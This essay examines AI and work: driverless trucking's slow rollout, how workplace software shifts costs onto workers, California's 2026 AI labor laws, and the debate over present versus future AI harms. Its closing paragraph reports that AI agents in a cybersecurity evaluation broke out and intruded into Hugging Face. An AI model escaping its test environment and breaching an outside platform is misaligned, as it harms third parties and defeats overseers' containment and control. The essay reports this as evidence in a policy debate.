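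One of the new routes runs about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which is nearly 17 hours of driving at 60 mph. The hours-of-service rules would require a lone driver to stop for ten hours on the way, so the trip would take about 27 hours. A driverless truck needs to stop only for fuel and inspections. Levy had predicted in her draft that this would make driverless trucks attractive.

Paxton (2026) reported in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that by June 2026 Aurora had covered 440,000 miles and Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large carrier, had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. In July Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, and its manufacturing partner Roush aimed to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

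Other companies are close behind. Kodiak said in September that it would begin driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The company also said that its safety case, the documented argument that the truck is safe enough, was 93 percent complete. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn.

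Levy's doubt about network coordination was wrong. Aurora's trucks drive fixed highway routes between cities, the part of the job that the model assigns to machines, and they do it on ordinary roads, without the special lanes Geuna thought necessary. A 2020 chapter by Levy and Pegah Moradi also described AI's practical abilities as quite limited, which was reasonable at the time but isn't true in 2026.

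Her argument about law has held up better. California issued its first permits for testing heavy autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The permits allow only testing, while Aurora had begun commercial service in Texas more than a year earlier. The law has affected where driverless trucks operate more than whether they operate.

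The strongest evidence for her case is the small scale of driverless trucking. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so all the miles Aurora's trucks had driven by June 2026 equal about four or five drivers' work for a year. Even 200 trucks would be only one for every 10,000 of the country's two million long-haul drivers. Aurora also lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026).

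Small numbers at the start don't prove that the slope will stay gentle, however. Suppose that the industry builds 1,000 driverless trucks in the first year and doubles its output every year, and that each truck does the work of three drivers because it hardly ever stops. These assumptions are invented and probably too fast, but they give the following result:

| End of year | Driverless trucks built so far | Drivers' jobs replaced | Share of two million |
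|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 2% |
| 7 | 127,000 | 381,000 | 19% |
| 8 | 255,000 | 765,000 | 38% |
| 9 | 511,000 | 1,533,000 | 77% |

For the first four years this would look like Levy's slope, and then more than half of all the jobs would disappear in two years. Whether output could keep doubling depends on factories, law and demand for freight, the kinds of obstacles Levy points to. High turnover would limit layoffs in the early years, because a carrier whose drivers are always leaving can shrink by not hiring, but it would not help much in years eight and nine.

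Levy has not changed her position much. The abstract for her September 2025 talk in Toronto, Munk School's *RoboTruckers* (2025), repeats most of the 2022 abstract almost word for word, including the statement that the trucker is "still in the cab". That was true of nearly every trucker in the United States, though Aurora was already running trucks in Texas that didn't need a driver.

### Jobs outside trucking

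The evidence on AI and employment more generally is mixed, and it changes quickly. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found from payroll records that employment had fallen by 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. That October, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young programmers and customer-service staff are a small part of the workforce.

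Forecasts of full automation vary more. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The earlier date would seriously weaken Levy's argument that machines will never be able to do some parts of a job. It would weaken her argument about adoption less, because somebody would still have to build the trucks and change the laws, though very capable AI might speed up both.

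Even if new jobs replace the old ones, truckers may not get them. Autor, one of the economists who once thought truck driving was safe from automation, makes this point in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*. If a million jobs disappear and a million appear, he says, the people who take the new ones "are not usually the people displaced". Levy also doubts plans to retrain truckers for leadership positions. She told Phenomenal World that anyone who expects that to work "hasn't spoken to many truck drivers".

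## How AI moves risk onto workers, and how this bears on AI safety

AI can cost workers money without taking their jobs. In their 2020 chapter *The Future of Work in the Age of AI*, Pegah Moradi and Levy argue that firms use AI to move risks onto their workers. An employer who pays a fixed wage for fixed hours bears most of the cost when customers don't turn up, staff steal, or work goes slowly. Moradi and Levy describe four ways software helps the employer pass that cost on to workers: scheduling staff by predicted demand, narrowing what counts as paid work, predicting theft and fraud, and measuring productivity.

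These practices are older than AI. Shops sent staff home on quiet afternoons long before they had software to predict slow periods, and truckers have waited unpaid at warehouses for decades. AI lets a firm do such things more often, in smaller increments and with less effort from managers.

### Who pays for a slow afternoon

According to Moneywise, service businesses traditionally planned shifts ahead and accepted sometimes being overstaffed or understaffed. "Just-in-time" scheduling software uses sales and customer numbers to match staff to expected demand. As a result, workers get shifts with very little notice, their hours vary from week to week, and some shifts are very short, Levy writes in *In the name of efficiency, workplace AI technologies shift burdens*, an essay on downes.ca written shortly before *Data Driven* came out.

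Suppose five people are working in a shop for $15 an hour, and the software predicts two slow hours. The manager sends two of them home for those hours, which saves the firm $60 for labor it didn't need and leaves each of the two workers $30 poorer. The shop has the same number of customers either way, but the cost of the slow hours has moved from the firm to the workers.

That $30 probably matters more to each worker than the $60 does to the firm. Someone who works 30 hours a week at this wage earns $450, so they lose almost 7 percent of a week's pay after already paying for the bus and childcare. A chain with hundreds of shops can offset a slow afternoon in one shop with a busy one in another. Levy adds that erratic schedules make it hard to take a second job, attend classes or look after a family, and that research has also found effects on workers' children.

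In the same essay she calls AI "fundamentally a reallocator of burdens from firms to workers", which is too sweeping. If the software predicted the slow afternoon two weeks ahead, the two workers could make other plans, and the forecast would save everybody some time. Much of the harm comes from the short notice, and employers can choose to give more warning.

### Paid minutes, suspected thieves and productivity scores

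An employer who pays by the hour normally pays for the gaps between tasks too. Software that tracks work closely makes it easier to pay only for the tasks, so the worker bears the cost of any waiting. Ride-hailing apps do this when they pay drivers by the trip. Paying truckers by the mile has the same effect and doesn't require AI.

Ordinary payroll software can also reduce the hours an employer pays for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes wage losses from edited time records, rounding and automatic meal deductions. If the software deducts a half-hour lunch that a $15-an-hour worker never gets to take, the worker loses $7.50 a shift, or $1,875 over 250 shifts. Some losses are accidental. Oregon state workers reached a $15 million settlement over wage errors after the state introduced a new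 payroll system. That case is evidence of bad software more than of a plan to shift costs, but the workers still went without the money.

Theft used to be mainly the firm's risk, but when a firm uses software to predict which employees are stealing, honest employees face a greater risk of being falsely accused. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees steal. The software flags 9 of them, along with 5 percent of the 990 honest employees, or about 50 people. About 85 percent of the people flagged are therefore innocent. A suspicious manager can also accuse the wrong person, and good software might make fewer mistakes. But the firm gains from every theft it prevents, while most of the harm from the software's errors falls on innocent employees.

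The fourth mechanism, measuring productivity, shifts the risk that work will go slowly for reasons outside the worker's control. The employer bears most of that risk when it pays an hourly wage, but the worker bears it when pay or continued employment depends on a score. Levy's essay mentions a *New York Times* investigation that found employers monitoring even hospice chaplains. A chaplain who spends the afternoon with one dying patient will have a lower count than a colleague who makes five short visits. Workers also have to do unproductive extra work to make their work visible to the software, such as jiggling a mouse.

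Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes "surveillance pay", in which algorithms help set what people earn. Researchers first documented it among ride-hail and food-delivery workers, but an audit of 500 vendors of AI labor-management products suggests that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail now use automated surveillance and decision systems too. The audit is good evidence of what employers can buy, but it doesn't show how many workers are paid this way.

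Workplace monitoring can be intimate. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of a 2026 bill, webcams can record workers' facial expressions and shifts in posture to judge whether they are paying attention. Employers can also track workers' sweat, body temperature and how often they go to the bathroom.

### Giving the risk back

Moradi and Levy want the law to return some of these costs to firms. They suggest fair scheduling laws, wider overtime coverage and limits on forced arbitration.

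Several US states and cities have passed fair scheduling laws, which require employers to give notice of shifts and to pay workers for late changes. If such a law required half pay for canceled hours, the firm in the example would pay $30 for the slow afternoon, and each worker would lose $15 instead of $30. The firm would also have a reason to plan better. But it might respond by scheduling only three people from the start, which would give the other two more certainty about their hours but less work.

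In her essay, Levy supports ending truckers' exemption from overtime pay. Wider overtime coverage would help truckers and others who work very long hours, but not shop workers who can't get enough hours. Levy also wants the law to protect workers' ability to organize, because monitoring of office software can discourage them from discussing a union.

Forced arbitration clauses require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often prevent them from bringing a claim as a group. This makes small losses hard to recover, because few lawyers would take one worker's case over $1,875 in missed lunches, though many would take it for a thousand workers together. Workers already have a legal right to much of this money but lack a practical way to get it.

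### What California did in 2026

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI and monitoring at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Law | Main effect |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs, relocations and closures must include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses |
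| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system |
| AB 1331 | Employers generally may not use surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |

SB 947 is the bill most relevant to risk-shifting. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier version that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. The narrower bill passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the California Senate page of its author, Jerry McNerney. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties.

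The law takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person finds the system's output inaccurate or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used. In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely mainly on the system.

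These protections are weaker than they look. The person checking a decision may use the same data that produced it, so a manager could confirm a low productivity score by looking at the low numbers behind it. The research on self-driving vehicles found that people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention, and a manager who approves the software's recommendations all day may do the same. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though officials can also seek punitive damages in court.

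Legislators also cut the bill back before passing it. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their last 12 months of data. They also covered "deactivation", when an app company shuts a worker out of an account. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. One advantage is that an arbitration clause signed by a worker doesn't bind the state, but workers will depend on busy officials to take up their cases.

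SB 947 would help an honest employee whom the software flags as a thief, or a chaplain facing dismissal over a low visit count. It would not help the two shop workers, because losing two hours' work is neither discipline nor dismissal, and the bill doesn't require employers to pay for waiting time. Moradi and Levy's remedies would give workers money or make it easier to claim, while SB 947 mostly gives them a review of the decision and an explanation.

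A safety exception in AB 1883 may allow the brain-wave cap that Levy found companies selling to trucking fleets, which the bill otherwise seems to ban. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), says the section "does not prohibit" using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", and vendors sell the cap to catch tired drivers. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI for purposes such as inferring emotions. The final wording is less clear, and a court may have to decide whether the cap is legal. Cameras that watch a driver's eyelids are probably legal in any case, because they don't measure the nervous system and tiredness isn't obviously an emotion.

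Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called California's AI labor laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said there was much more to do (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Both statements seem right, since employers previously faced almost no rules of this kind.

Besides the layoff notices, Newsom signed laws that September to stop AI from replacing state university faculty and public school employees, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored many of the bills.

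### Counting jobs and valuing them

"It does matter, certainly, to count jobs", Levy said in a November 2023 talk, but she called it "equally important" to ask what the work is like and how it feels to do it, according to Boston University's *New Surveillance Technologies ‘Change the Dignity of Work’*. Dignity is harder to measure than employment, she said, and changes to it arguably affect many more workers than displacement does.

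She is probably right about the numbers, since monitoring reaches people who keep their jobs. But losing a job usually hurts a person much more than being monitored, so the numbers don't settle which problem is worse. If AI put a third of the workforce out of work, displacement would clearly be the bigger problem. The two also make each other worse, because employees who expect a machine to replace them can't easily refuse a camera.

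Levy was contrasting the quality of work with forecasts of job loss, not with fears about AI escaping human control. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about extinction or loss of control, and the posted list of signatories to a 2023 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) statement on AI harms does not include her.

### Present and future harms

Others have argued directly about how to weigh present harms against future ones. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, other academics and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft it and collect signatures, said the most common objection they heard was that the statement distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

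The FAccT statement emphasizes existing research and does not mention extinction. Its signatories say that their field has long anticipated harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and they urge policymakers to use the tools that already exist. The signatories include Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, known for their work on bias in AI. Chan also signed, as did Roman Yampolskiy, who has long warned that advanced AI may be impossible to control, so signing evidently didn't require anyone to dismiss the longer-term risks.

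In March 2024, Data & Society and other groups, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, sent the US commerce secretary a more pointed letter about the government's new AI Safety Institute. The signatories insisted that dealing with theoretical risks begins with the ways AI is harming people now. They also wanted the Safety Institute to measure harms with evidence-based methods. This is a sensible standard for harms like biased hiring, which researchers can observe. It is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for good data on one would defeat the purpose of trying to prevent it.

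In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI safety researchers should pay more attention to labor. They argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be that workers lose agency and economic dignity. They cite research that found job posts for writing and coding on online labor markets fell 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared. They also connect the replacement of workers to control of society as a whole, because people have influence partly through their work and could lose some of it if they are replaced. They are mostly concerned with displacement, but monitoring could also weaken the influence of people who keep their jobs if it makes them afraid to organize.

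Their case is a better argument for more research on work than for redirecting safety research. Some of their proposals, such as royalties for artists whose work is used to train AI, would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. The two kinds of research also need different skills. Training in labor economics, for example, is little help in finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

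Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply that present and future harms have common causes and that people need not choose between them. One cause is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. Their example is a health system meant to allocate care by need, which used past spending to measure need. The system discriminated against Black patients because the US had historically spent less on them. The other cause is competition and weak accountability, which together encourage organizations to deploy AI before it is safe. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, more public control over computing power and more money for safety research. They accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

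Productivity scores fit the first cause well, since a hospice that wants good care but counts visits has made much the same mistake as the health system. Scheduling doesn't fit it, because software that sends two workers home to save $60 is doing exactly what the employer wants. Making that software more reliable would only make it better at shifting the cost onto workers, so technical work on getting AI to follow its operator's intentions won't solve this problem. The workers need some power over the operator, through law or a union.

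Weak accountability is a better link between the two kinds of harm. SB 947 is a modest example of the human oversight that Brauner and Chan recommend, and its limits are also relevant to more dangerous systems. A reviewer who sees only the system's own data, or has no time to check it, provides little protection, whether the decision is about a dismissal or a weapon.

Some of the harms that people called speculative in 2024 have since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation published in August by the independent evaluator METR. This was far less serious than the catastrophe the 2023 signatories feared. But a safety institute that began with existing harms, as the 2024 letter asked, would now have to include AI agents breaking out of their tests.
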